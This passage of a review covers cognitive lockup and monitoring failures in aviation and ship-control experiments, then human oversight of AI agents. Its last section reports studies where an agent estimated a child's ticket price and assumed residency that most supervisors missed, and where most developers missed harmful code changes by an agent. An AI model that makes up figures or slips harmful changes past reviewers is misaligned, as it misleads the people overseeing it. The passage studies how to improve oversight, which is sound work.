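The delay is weak evidence about the effect of diagnosis itself, because participants had no other fault to deal with when the first one occurred and were busy when the second one did. Mental arithmetic might have delayed them just as much. Some delay would also be sensible by Moray's own argument about rare checking.

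### Four subsystems on a ship

Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues (1996), in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, came closer to the double task of monitoring while diagnosing. Their participants supervised four independent subsystems of a ship and adjusted any that deviated from its proper state. To choose the right correction, they first had to find the cause by requesting more information about the subsystem. The researchers varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how prone each subsystem was to them.

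Participants generally ignored monitoring while they were diagnosing a disturbance, and they tended not to break off a diagnosis. They could have stabilised a second faulty subsystem to gain time, but according to Mioch and colleagues, most did not. If limited capacity were the whole explanation, participants should have welcomed a way to put one fault on hold, though they would first have had to notice the second fault.

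Because the subsystems were independent, a participant working on one fault learned nothing about the state of the others. The same is true of a pilot who has to watch the autopilot while dealing with a landing-gear problem. The experiment is good evidence that people neglect monitoring during diagnosis. But the researchers varied the number and likelihood of the disturbances, not the kind of work, so the experiment cannot show whether people would neglect monitoring less during other work of the same difficulty. Participants also differed widely in strategy and reasoning ability, so the general pattern may not hold for every supervisor.

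### Noticing the second fault but leaving it

People can also notice a second fault and put off dealing with it. Meij (2004), in *Sticking to plans*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, investigated whether lockup comes from limited capacity or from a bias in decisions. In the experiments, participants watched for fires on a simulated ship, worked out how urgent each fire was and how to treat it, and chose which to fight if there were two. According to Mioch and colleagues, participants detected the second fire but left it until they had put out the first. They made a poor choice about what to do next, even though they had monitored the ship well enough.

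In one experiment, Meij made the diagnosis harder and varied whether the second fire broke out while participants were diagnosing the first or after they had finished. Mioch and colleagues report that the harder diagnosis did not affect when participants detected the second fire.

This is the closest anyone in this line of research came to testing whether diagnosis in particular narrows attention. The result counts against the idea, because a harder diagnosis should have delayed detection and didn't. But the experiment compared hard diagnoses with easy ones, so it mainly tested the effect of difficulty. The fires were also easy to see. In a later version of the task, each one appeared as a coloured triangle on a picture of the ship. People may notice a new symbol without deliberately checking for it, but they have to check an altimeter to notice a slow change. This might be why Meij's participants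 detected the second fire while those on Kerstholt's simulated ship neglected their monitoring.

The difference between missing a failure and postponing a response to it affects how to classify Eastern 401. Mioch and colleagues call the crash the most famous example of cognitive lockup. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, a review from the Safety Matters Foundation in India, argues that it better illustrates distraction and failure to detect a problem. The voice recording supports Singh, since nothing on it suggests that either pilot noticed the descent before the last few seconds and chose to deal with it later.

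Meij concluded that lockup is mainly a decision-making bias. Participants were less prone to it when the benefits of switching clearly outweighed the drawbacks, but they still showed it to some extent. They were also more likely to stay with a fire if they had put a lot into it and had almost finished.

### A diagnosis that is nearly finished

In *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (2011), Schreuder and Mioch used the fire task to test how much being nearly finished matters. Their 46 participants were aged 18 to 35, and most were students or worked at a research institute. To find the right treatment for a fire, participants asked up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone was injured or oil was burning. They then followed the answers through a printed decision tree to one of seven actions.

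In the test scenarios, an urgent fire broke out while participants were diagnosing a normal one, after either their first or third question about it. The urgent fire was worth three points and the normal fire one, and participants lost that many points if they let the fire burn down. The researchers set the timing so that anyone who finished dealing with the normal fire first would lose the urgent one.

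Participants finished the normal fire before turning to the urgent one in 11% of scenarios when they had asked one question, and in 43% when they had asked three. On average, they took 4.1 seconds to turn to the urgent fire after one question and 5.9 seconds after three, compared with 1.1 seconds to respond to the first fire of a scenario. The program exaggerated these delays because it froze for four seconds after every question about a normal fire. The freeze was equally long in both conditions, so it alone does not explain why participants stayed with the normal fire more often when they had nearly finished.

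Finishing first was not always a mistake given what participants knew, because they could not see how long the urgent fire would take to burn down. When the deadline for the normal fire was tight, switching meant losing that fire and ending up with 3 − 1 = 2 points. Finishing first would earn 4 points if they could still save the urgent fire, and −2 if they could not. If p is the chance of saving both, finishing first is worth

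4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

points on average, which is more than 2 if p is above two-thirds. A confident participant therefore had a reason to stay.

When the deadline was generous, participants who switched had time to deal with both fires, so finishing first could not earn them more. Yet the researchers found no sign that the deadline affected how often people finished first. The scenarios with a generous deadline are therefore better evidence of a bias.

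Participants improved with experience, finishing the normal fire first in 34% of scenarios on their first attempt and 21% on their second. Being nearly finished still affected what they did on the second attempt.

These participants knew how close they were to an answer, because the decision tree never required more than four questions. Someone investigating a real fault does not know how close they are, but may believe that the next test will reveal the cause. The captain and first officer of Eastern 401 discussed the lens assembly for more than two minutes and may have felt throughout that they had almost solved the problem. If that feeling is enough to keep people from switching tasks, they could stay focused on a diagnosis for as long as an answer seems close, though Schreuder and Mioch did not test this.

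### Time pressure and the cost of switching

Mioch and colleagues built cognitive lockup into a computer model of a pilot. Each of the simulated pilot's goals has a priority, which rises while the goal is waiting. The pilot drops goal A for goal B only when

priority of B > priority of A + switching cost

Suppose a pilot is working on a diagnosis with a priority of 6, and the switching cost is 2. A warning starts with a priority of 5, which rises by 1 every ten seconds. The pilot will switch after 30 seconds, when the warning's priority passes 8. If the switching cost is 4, the pilot will switch after 50 seconds. The formula describes people who postpone a known problem, like Meij's participants. It does not describe a pilot who has not noticed a failure, because that pilot has no second goal to switch to, however important the failure is.

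In this model, the switching cost increases when time pressure, measured as the time a task requires divided by the time available, exceeds 0.75. The model leaves out the difficulty of the reasoning because Meij had found that it made no difference.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Schreuder and Mioch's experiment, the normal fire took up at least 88% of the available time under the tight deadline and at most 40% under the generous one, but the difference did not affect switching. By contrast, *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011) describes an experiment with 16 pilots in a high-fidelity flight simulator. The researchers measured how long pilots took to start on a new, high-priority task, and concluded that time pressure and a larger number of tasks made lockup more likely. Singh's review states in one place that time pressure increased lockup in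 the fire experiment, but in another it correctly states that time pressure had no strong effect.

A heavy load can even make people switch tasks too often. Schreuder and Mioch cite a 2006 study by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman in which participants handled emergencies on a ship. When the load was high in every respect the researchers measured, participants no longer knew what to do and switched tasks much more often than the best strategy required. A supervisor who switches between alarms too often may monitor as badly as one who never looks away from a single fault, but needs a different remedy.

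### The order pilots learn

Pilots learn a standard order of priority for competing tasks: fly the aircraft, navigate, communicate, and then manage the aircraft's systems. Iani and Wickens (2004), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, cite a 1996 paper by Schutte and Trujillo on how crews manage tasks in abnormal situations for this order. Under it, the crew of Eastern 401 should have given their altitude the highest priority and the nose-gear light the lowest.

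Iani and Wickens also cite Schutte and Trujillo's paper, along with a 2000 study by Colvin, as evidence that people give more attention to more important tasks. Colvin asked pilots what determined the order in which they did things, and they named a task's importance, the procedures and how close the task was to completion. When Colvin analysed what the pilots actually did, importance had a strong effect, but closeness to completion had only a limited one, which does not fit well with the fire experiment. Pilots may be better at leaving a nearly finished task because their training gives them an order to follow, whereas Schreuder and Mioch's participants had only about fifteen minutes of practice.

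Iani and Wickens also describe a 2001 experiment in which Suroteguh and Funk had participants respond to system failures in a simulator that reproduced only part of a pilot's job. With a higher workload, participants started tasks late and prioritised them less well. Because they had failures to handle whatever the workload, the experiment shows how extra work affects people who are dealing with faults, not how a fault affects people's monitoring.

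Task length may also matter. Moray and colleagues found in 1991 that operators with several tasks of different lengths preferred to start with the longest. If supervisors do the same, they will put a long diagnosis before a one-second glance at an altimeter. This is the worse order, because glancing first would hardly delay the diagnosis.

### Staying with a task after a mistake

A diagnosis often includes failed attempts, such as the Eastern first officer's attempts to put the lens back. An experiment published in 2023 tested whether failing at a task keeps people's attention on it. Thirty-three engineering students worked on a flight simulation with tracking, fuel-management and monitoring tasks similar to those in Parasuraman's experiments. They also had to enter a radio frequency before a button disappeared. The researchers kept adjusting the time limit so that students failed this radio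 task about half the time.

Soon after each of these radio tasks, another one began just as a red warning light came on. The students had three seconds to click on the light and ten to complete the radio task, so it made sense to deal with the light first. When the light came on a quarter of a second after the previous radio task ended, students missed it 36% of the time if they had just failed that task and 21% if they had succeeded. When it came on after one second, they missed it 19% of the time after a failure and 7% after a success. After two or three seconds, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

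Students who had failed also clicked on the radio panel more than eight times as often as those who had succeeded, mostly within the first two seconds. They were probably still trying to finish the entry when the button disappeared, while students who had succeeded had nothing left to enter. The extra misses may therefore come from having an unfinished task rather than from failing at it. The researchers could make failures common but could not decide which attempts would fail, so a brief lapse of attention might also have caused a student to miss both the radio deadline and the light.

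An effect that fades within a couple of seconds cannot by itself explain why a crew ignores the altitude for minutes. It could matter more if every failed attempt at diagnosis renewed it, but the students never had to work out why something had gone wrong, so the experiment didn't test this.

### Compelling displays

Wickens's 2005 review names both fault management and compelling displays, such as realistic three-dimensional ones, as causes of tunnelling, but less experimental work supports the claim about fault management. Iani and Wickens gave four examples of research on tunnelling in 2004. Three concerned displays, and only the experiment by Kerstholt and colleagues concerned faults.

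Iani and Wickens tested one such display with 40 pilots with an average of 430 hours of flying experience. The pilots flew three approaches by hand in a simulator. Half saw the route as a tunnel of green boxes drawn over a picture of the terrain, and the other half followed written headings and altitudes. Other researchers had worried that pilots would become absorbed in the tunnel and neglect everything else.

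During the last approach, a storm on the map changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between a short route and a detour. The storm moved too slowly for anyone to see the change as it happened. In the 2007 version of the study, Iani and Wickens report that 60% of the pilots with the tunnel said afterwards that they had noticed the change, compared with 20% of the others.

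| Warning from a controller | Noticed with the tunnel | Noticed without the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| No | 40% | 0% |
| Yes | 80% | 40% |

Monitoring was therefore better with the display that was supposed to absorb pilots' attention. The tunnel also made flying much easier. Pilots who used it were 15 metres off their path on average, compared with 203 metres for the others. Iani and Wickens suggest that the easier flying left pilots with more attention for the weather.

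Earlier studies had found that pilots with such displays could miss surprising events, but those events could be seen only by looking outside the aircraft. In this experiment, the storm was on a cockpit display, and watching the weather was part of the pilots' job. The results depend on what pilots remembered after the flight, and each percentage in the table comes from only ten pilots.

The tunnel made the pilots' main task easier, whereas a fault usually gives a supervisor more to do. A pilot can keep looking at a display and still have attention to spare, but this is less likely for someone trying to keep several possible explanations for a fault in mind. Iani and Wickens gave their pilots no fault to diagnose, so their experiment cannot show which of the two causes is stronger.

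### Diagnosis and equally demanding work

The experiments made these comparisons:

| Experiment | Work in progress | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Moray and Rotenberg | Handling a fault | First fault and second fault |
| Kerstholt and colleagues | Diagnosing a ship's subsystem | Different numbers and probabilities of disturbances |
| Meij | Diagnosing or fighting a fire | Easier and harder diagnosis; second fire during or after diagnosis |
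| Schreuder and Mioch | Diagnosing a fire | Early and late in the diagnosis; tight and generous deadlines |
| 2023 experiment | Entering a radio frequency | After failure and after success |
| Iani and Wickens | Flying an approach | Tunnel and separate instructions |

None of these experiments compares diagnosis with an equally demanding task of a different kind, so the claim that diagnosis has a special effect is untested. Meij came closest by comparing a second fire during diagnosis with one after it, but fighting a fire that the operator has already diagnosed may be easier than diagnosing it. Singh's review of research up to 2024 still called for controlled studies to distinguish cognitive lockup from related problems such as fixation.

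A suitable control task for pilots might be to plan a route to another airport after the weather there has changed. Like diagnosis, this involves reading, reasoning and remembering several possibilities, but nothing on the aircraft is broken. Researchers could adjust the two tasks until pilots took equally long over them and rated them equally difficult, then have the autopilot silently stop holding altitude at the same point in each.

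Such an experiment would have to be large if each pilot could be surprised only once. Suppose 30% of pilots would miss the failure while planning a route and 50% while diagnosing a fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 93 pilots in each group, or 186 in total. The high-fidelity simulator experiment on task load had 16 pilots.

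## Remedies that have been tried

Most remedies for missed failures come from airlines and accident investigators, who adopted them after something had gone wrong because they seemed sensible. Only two of the remedies below have been tested in a controlled experiment. Both are changes to the equipment, and neither experiment gave people a separate fault to diagnose.

### One pilot on the fault, one on the flight path

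The simplest remedy is to have one pilot diagnose the fault while the other monitors the flight path. When both pilots are absorbed in the same fault, they stop monitoring the flight path at the same time. In the earlier example, one pilot who stayed out of the diagnosis and glanced at the altimeter every 30 seconds on average would be as likely to catch the descent as two pilots who each looked independently once a minute.

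When one pilot works on the fault and the other monitors the autopilot, the first loses a second opinion. The second has to keep watching an autopilot that almost always works while an interesting problem is being solved in the next seat.

Nobody on Eastern 401 divided the work. According to the FAA's *Eastern Airlines Flight 401, N310EA*, captains of the time had absolute control and other crew members generally waited for their orders. If the captain did not assign someone to fly, nobody else was likely to suggest it. Checking the nose gear through the optical sight at night also took two people. In *Safety Recommendations A-73-11 thru 13* (1973), the NTSB asked the FAA to require a lamp switch near the sight and a placard explaining how to use the system, so that one person could do the check alone. A second person would then have less reason to join in.

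An airline's rules can undermine the division of duties between pilots. Sumwalt and colleagues compared several airlines' procedures for programming the flight computer. One airline wanted one pilot only to monitor and control the aircraft, but it had the pilot flying do the programming when the autopilot was on. At another, the pilot flying decided what to enter during climbs and descents, and the other pilot typed it in. The researchers preferred the second arrangement because so many of their incident reports involved programming. This was an informed judgement, and they did not measure whether crews at the second airline monitored better.

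Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, in ASRS Directline, also advise crews to assign the two roles explicitly, especially when something is wrong with the aircraft. One of the pilots who forgot to reset the altimeters after a pressurisation fault had reached the same conclusion, writing that in future one person would fly while the other did the troubleshooting.

Airlines now teach this as part of *crew resource management*, training in how a crew divides work, communicates and challenges mistakes. The FAA names Eastern 401 as one of the accidents that led to the training, and later made it compulsory for airlines. The evidence that it works is less clear than its popularity suggests. In the 1990s, the US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined a set of airline accidents. It judged that pilots had not correctly used the training's principles in about 15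 of them, or at least a third. In one, a 1994 crash at Charlotte that killed 37 people, the first officer did not question a wrong order from the captain.

So accidents that the training should prevent were still happening. But a collection of accidents cannot show how many others the training prevented. The Charlotte crash also involved a failure to challenge a decision, which is a different problem from two pilots working on the same fault.

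### From a chime to a ground warning

The NTSB's other request in 1973 was that the amber altitude-alert light on Eastern's L-1011s flash below 2,500 feet as well as above. With that change, the light would have flashed for the last minute and a half of Flight 401, and a pilot who looked up at any point in that time could have seen it.

A *ground proximity warning system* sounds when the aircraft is coming dangerously close to the ground. Unlike an altitude alert, it does not depend on the altitude the crew have selected. The FAA began requiring these systems on large airliners in the mid-1970s.

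The original system gives about 15 seconds' warning, as Learmount reported on FlightGlobal. On Eastern 401, that would have roughly doubled the time the crew had to react. The enhanced version gives about a minute. It compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map and shows the crew the ground around them. American Airlines planned to fit it to its whole fleet by mid-1999.

The original system did not end crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. Sumwalt and colleagues cite an International Civil Aviation Organization review of 24 such accidents between 1984 and 1994. In half of them, the crew had not monitored properly. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Learmount reported a belief that the enhanced system could have prevented the crash.

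These accidents show the limits of the original ground-warning system, but not how many crashes it prevented. Even a fall in accidents after the mid-1970s would be hard to attribute to the warnings alone. After Eastern 401, for example, the NTSB also asked the FAA to consider procedures for controllers to help crews whose altitude had changed markedly. Ground warnings also don't help a crew that unknowingly descends from 18,000 feet to 17,000, where the danger is another aircraft.

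Making alerts louder or more frequent does not guarantee that people will notice them. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, explain this with Michael Posner and Stanislas Dehaene's theory of attention. To attend to something new, a person has to disengage from the current task, shift attention, and then engage with the new thing. An alarm provides something to shift to, but it may not disengage a person who is absorbed in a task. They also cite research suggesting that several alarms at once can confuse people.

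Another problem is that routine chimes far outnumber those that signal a deviation. Suppose a pilot hears six routine chimes on every flight, and the aircraft strays from its altitude once in 4,000 flights, about the rate in IATA's reports. The pilot will hear about 24,000 routine chimes for each one that signals a deviation. Adding more chimes would make each one even less informative.

An altitude alert also doesn't help if the crew enter the wrong altitude, because it stays silent while they fly to it. According to Aviation Week's *The 'Point and Shoot' Method*, wrongly set alerters played a part in 58% of the altitude deviations in one set of data, and several major airlines had found much the same.

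### Call-outs and pointing

Airlines have tried to prevent wrong settings with altitude-awareness programmes. The best documented is that of USAir, later renamed US Airways, which was operating about 3,000 flights a day in 1990 and had a growing number of altitude deviations. It developed the programme with its pilots' union. Pope (1993), in *Research Identifies Common Errors Behind Altitude Deviations*, describes four procedures:

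1. The pilot who is not flying talks to the controller and accepts the new altitude.
2. The pilot who spoke to the controller sets it on the alerter or the autopilot's control panel.
3. That pilot says the altitude aloud and points at the setting until the other pilot repeats it.
4. The pilot flying makes a call when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the new altitude.

The first three steps are meant to ensure that the crew enter the right number into the equipment. Only the fourth deals with a crew who are looking elsewhere as the aircraft reaches its altitude.

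US Airways tracked its deviation rate monthly, compared it with other airlines' rates and concluded that the programme had "significantly lowered" its own rate. Of 492 pilots who answered a survey, 465 said the procedures had increased their awareness. In 1995, the Flight Safety Foundation called such programmes "proven".

A fall in deviations after USAir started its programme would not prove that the programme worked, because the airline started it when deviations were high, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one whether or not anybody intervenes. On the other hand, the airline's pilots could report a deviation during the study without risking their licences, as long as they had not grossly broken the rules or created a serious hazard. This should have increased the number of reports, so a fall in spite of it would be more convincing. Learmount reported that Britain's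 air traffic service also launched an awareness programme for crews and a new reporting system in the same year, 1990, which complicates any comparison of reports before and after.

Altitude deviations continued. In 2014 the Flight Safety Foundation quoted an FAA official as saying that they had been the largest single item in pilots' voluntary reports for a decade. That ranking does not show whether they became rarer.

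The individual incidents at USAir are more useful for judging how the procedures work when a crew are busy with a fault. Pilots reported 88 incidents during the study, and analysts found 109 main errors in them. Of these, 58 were slips in taking in or handling information, such as hearing or setting the wrong altitude. Another 21 were poor decisions, 19 were failures to prioritise or divide tasks, and 11 were equipment malfunctions.

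In 14 incidents, neither pilot was paying attention during the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent. Most of these crews said that both pilots were preoccupied with something such as a navigation or equipment problem. The call at 1,000 feet should have prevented these lapses, but a pilot has to be watching the altimeter to know when to make it. The controller's message prompts the pointing, so Norman and Shallice's model predicts that pilots diagnosing a fault will be less likely to omit the pointing than the call. Pope's figures are consistent with this prediction but do not test it, because nobody counted the crews who made the call while dealing with a fault.

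Pointing can also fail. In eight of the incidents, the pilot talking to the controller misheard the altitude and the other pilot had not been listening to the radio, so repeating the altitude could only confirm the mistake. A pilot who is busy with a fault may well not be listening either.

### Deferring work and switching on purpose

Crews can also choose when to take on other work. Sumwalt and colleagues found that 76% of the monitoring errors in the reports they studied began while the aircraft was climbing, descending or about to descend. They advise crews to leave paperwork, meals, passenger announcements and looking up charts until the aircraft is level.

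That figure is evidence of a higher risk only if crews spend much less than 76% of their flying time in these phases. Deferring paperwork does little harm in any case, but some faults cannot wait. The advice also would not have prevented the Eastern 401 crash, because the crew did most of their work on the light when the aircraft should have been level at 2,000 feet.

Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt advise pilots who must do several tasks at once to switch attention between them every few seconds, as they do when scanning their instruments. A pilot who looked at the altimeter every ten seconds would notice a descent at 1,000 feet per minute before the aircraft had lost more than about 170 feet. However, if each glance takes one second and resuming the diagnosis takes two more, monitoring takes 30% of the pilot's time away from the diagnosis.

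The advice is also difficult to follow. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt write that people naturally tend to stay with one task until it is finished, and that some tasks, such as programming an approach into the flight computer, are hard to interleave with anything else. They suspect that pilots could learn to combine two demanding tasks by practising them together, but call this speculation that needs to be tested in experiments.

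They also suggest treating every interruption as a warning sign. Many pilots who are interrupted during a checklist keep a thumb on the last item they completed. One of the three writers uses a short routine: he identifies the interruption, asks what he was doing before it, and decides how to get back to that. This might help a pilot who has just been called away from the instruments. It is less likely to help one who has been studying a wiring diagram for three minutes, because no new event triggers the routine.

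### Handing the automated task back

Parasuraman and colleagues tested briefly returning an automated task to manual control, a remedy that does not depend on anyone remembering to check. Participants did the same three tasks as in the earlier experiments, over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the computer took over again. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly got the task back. The control groups had automation throughout.

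During the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups were poor at detecting its failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the two groups that could be given the task back caught significantly more failures than before, and they continued to do so in later blocks. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual phase, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last through a long flight.

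It also does not show why the manual phase worked. Participants may have started expecting the meters to change, which under the SEEV model would make them look at the meters more often. They may also have become more alert because their routine had changed. The control groups continued without interruption, so a different interruption might have helped as much.

The main drawback of handing a task back to the supervisor is the extra work. Extra manual tasks make monitoring worse, so handing one back in the middle of a diagnosis could do harm. It makes more sense to do it during a quiet period, before anything has gone wrong.

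Flying by hand during a fault may also help in some cases, as the NTSB thought it would have on China Airlines 006. A pilot who is flying by hand can't easily join in someone else's diagnosis, which enforces the division of roles. But flying by hand takes nearly all of that pilot's attention, and the rest of the crew may need their help with a complicated fault.

### Taking the display away

When a person has trouble disengaging from something that absorbs them, a designer can remove it. *GHOST*, by Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, proposed this kind of countermeasure for pilots. Software would work out from the flight data what the pilot had been doing, detect a conflict with the goals of the flight, and intervene.

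Dehais and colleagues tested the idea in 2011 with 23 French defence staff and a real ground robot. Participants sat indoors and used a joystick and panoramic video to drive the robot close enough to a target to read a short word on each side. While they were doing this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, which made the robot take back control and set off for its base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a message under it, the control mode flashed twice, and the mission status changed to "Back to base". All participants had practised dealing with a low battery and knew they should let the robot return.

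Twelve people had only these signals. For the other 11, the video disappeared for one second. Then an explanation of what the robot was doing appeared in its place for three seconds and stayed over the restored video for three more. The robot stood still during this time.

| | Ordinary signals (12 people) | Display removed (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the battery failure | 4 | 11 |
| Let the robot return | 4 | 10 |
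| Share of time spent looking at the video after the failure | 91% | 60% |
| Rise in heart rate above resting level | 11.5 beats a minute | 1.6 beats a minute |

If the countermeasure had no effect, a difference this large in the number of people who let the robot return would occur by chance only about once in a hundred such experiments. The eight who kept trying to read the target were surprised by the robot's behaviour, but all said they had not noticed any of the signals.

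The countermeasure had several parts, and most of the results don't show how much each one contributed. The explanation told people what was happening, and stopping the robot gave them time to read it. The eye-tracking data from the first second are an exception, because the explanation had not yet appeared. In that second, nine of the 11 people looked away from the blank area where the video had been. Five looked at the battery gauge and three at the mission status. Removing the video was therefore enough to make most people look at a relevant display, although they might not have understood the problem as quickly without the explanation.

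The experiment also compared the countermeasure with three rather weak signals, all small, silent visual changes away from the video. A large message across the picture, or a spoken warning, might have worked just as well without hiding anything. The participants were reading a target rather than diagnosing a fault, so the experiment shows that the countermeasure can help people absorbed in a task, but not that it works during a diagnosis.

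One participant in the second group noticed the failure but carried on for 50 seconds, believing the battery had enough power left. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment, two of 13 pilots with a countermeasure continued to land although they knew it was dangerous. Redirecting attention cannot correct bad decisions like these, which were also the problem for Meij's participants.

Dehais and colleagues regard hiding information from the operator as a last resort for serious hazards, after ordinary alerts have failed. Hiding it even briefly could be dangerous in an aircraft, which cannot stop as the robot could while its operator had no picture. The system would also have to recognise reliably that someone was neglecting a hazard. This was easy in the experiment because the experimenter had caused the hazard and knew exactly when it began.

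Blanking a display to redirect someone's attention may not work during a diagnosis, because they may not be focused on a display. The captain and first officer of Eastern 401 were absorbed in a jammed plastic lens and a conversation about how it fitted, so blanking a display could not have interrupted them.

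## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

A programmer who has to find out why a server crashed can often pause a coding agent first. A paused agent makes no new mistakes, so the programmer may not have to monitor it while diagnosing the crash. A pilot working on a warning light doesn't have this option, because the aircraft keeps flying whatever the autopilot is doing.

### How the work differs from a cockpit

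Pausing an agent stops its work, and supervisors have to think of doing it before they become absorbed in the fault. Norman and Shallice's model predicts that absorbed people will omit unprompted steps like this. An agent that stops by itself and asks for approval avoids the problem, because its request prompts the supervisor. But the request has to come before any irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that a person asked only afterward has been notified but has no control.

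Agents also usually leave a record of what they did, so developers can watch an agent as it works or review its work afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found both practices. A pilot, by contrast, has to monitor altitude during the flight. If nobody uses an agent's work until the supervisor has approved it, detecting an error late wastes time but does little other harm, and the important question is whether the review catches the error. If the agent is sending messages or changing a live system, delay matters as much as it does in an aircraft.

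Other differences should make the double task harder. Reading an agent's record takes longer than glancing at an altimeter, and under the earlier formula for the best checking interval, a check that takes 100 times as long justifies an interval ten times as long. The errors are also harder to see. An altimeter reading of 1,500 feet is plainly wrong to a pilot who expects 2,000, but a wrong price in a spreadsheet looks much like a right one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Finding a plausible error takes reading and reasoning, as diagnosis does, so a supervisor can hardly do it between two tests of a broken server.

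One person may also run several agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as a problem of deciding which agents to scrutinize. The fan-out formula does not help once one of them takes a long time to diagnose.

Supervising an agent while diagnosing another fault should therefore be easier than a pilot's double task when the agent's work can wait, and may be harder when it cannot. None of the experiments below tested this by giving supervisors a separate fault to diagnose. Several gave them no other work, so those mainly show how well people supervise an agent when they can concentrate on it.

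### Missed errors without a second task

Even then, people miss many faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Most had intermediate Python skills. The agent wrote one function in each task. Two functions were correct, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

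Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They seldom skipped checking altogether, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks. The other 43 cases went wrong at different points:

| Why the silent defect remained | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
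| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One function was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. A supervisor may find it harder to think of that test while keeping the possible causes of another fault in mind.

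Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of the difference is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it, so it does not prove that more time would have helped. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had checked enough. When they missed the defect and gave a confidence rating, 79% of the ratings were four or five out of five that the code met the requirements.

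Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that a failure makes people more careful, but only briefly.

Even that cautious reading is open to doubt. If the effect of a visible failure wore off, detection should return to its ordinary level, but one in 11 (9%) is far below the 39% that participants managed when the silent defect came before the visible one in each round. The low figure also comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants resolving the silent defect. The visible defects also poorly represent faults that need diagnosis, because a comment explained what was wrong and participants dealt with each defect before starting the next task.

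Professional engineers can lose interest in an agent's work within a single task. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers at a software company in the Philippines use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated while the agent planned. Two looked away from the screen while it wrote and ran the code, and afterwards none could correctly say how many functions the script had.

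Nothing else was competing for the engineers' attention, so absorption in another task cannot explain their lack of interest. A vigilance decrement could, but the agent also produced a lot of text at the same stage, and the amount of reading may have put them off. It may also have been sensible to look away while the agent was busy. The researchers planted no error, so the study cannot show whether the lack of interest made the engineers miss one.

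*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect harmful code changes by an AI agent. The abstract reports no measure of divided attention.

### Three agents at once

In the first of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology company to give an agent three jobs at the same time. The jobs were to put a pizza in an online shopping basket, list a website's tuna appetisers, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The interface displayed the agent's plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the web pages it visited. Participants could take over the browser at any time.

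Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the final result was wrong in 16 of 31 attempts: one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside the state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

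Nobody did the same jobs one at a time, so a success rate of about half does not show that running three at once harmed monitoring. People might have failed the aquarium question even with nothing else to do.

This is nevertheless the study in which people are most likely to have had to monitor an agent while diagnosing another fault, though only by accident. The researchers chose jobs that sometimes went wrong, so a participant may well have been working out why the restaurant's website had failed while the agent was making up a price for the aquarium. Using the study as evidence would require knowing what each person was doing when each error occurred, but the published results give only overall outcomes and participants' comments.

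*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes another study of people working with several coding agents, with and without a tool for keeping track of them. Afterwards, participants rated how much mental effort it took to follow every agent and how much switching between them disrupted their focus. These ratings help judge whether a tool makes the work more bearable, but a supervisor who finds the work easy can still miss a failure.

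### Arithmetic while an agent works

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave supervisors a second task. Their 30 participants did two-digit sums while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to introduce two random errors into each column of 16 scores. Each eight-minute session had up to three columns. Participants earned one point for each correct sum and three for each correct score in the spreadsheet, and lost 12 for each wrong score. The researchers chose this penalty because people in pilot tests had overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller.

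Each participant worked with three interfaces, twice each:

- *Chat.* The agent's messages appeared in an ordinary chat window behind the sums.
- *Text in view.* A small window that stayed on top of the sums also displayed a short summary of what the agent was doing.
- *Sidekick.* The small window also had a picture of the agent's screen and a colour. A second AI model compared the screen before and after each action. The window turned yellow after more than three faulty actions in a row and orange after more than six. After more than eight it turned red, and the agent stopped. When the participant returned to the spreadsheet, the agent waited while a summary replayed what it had done.

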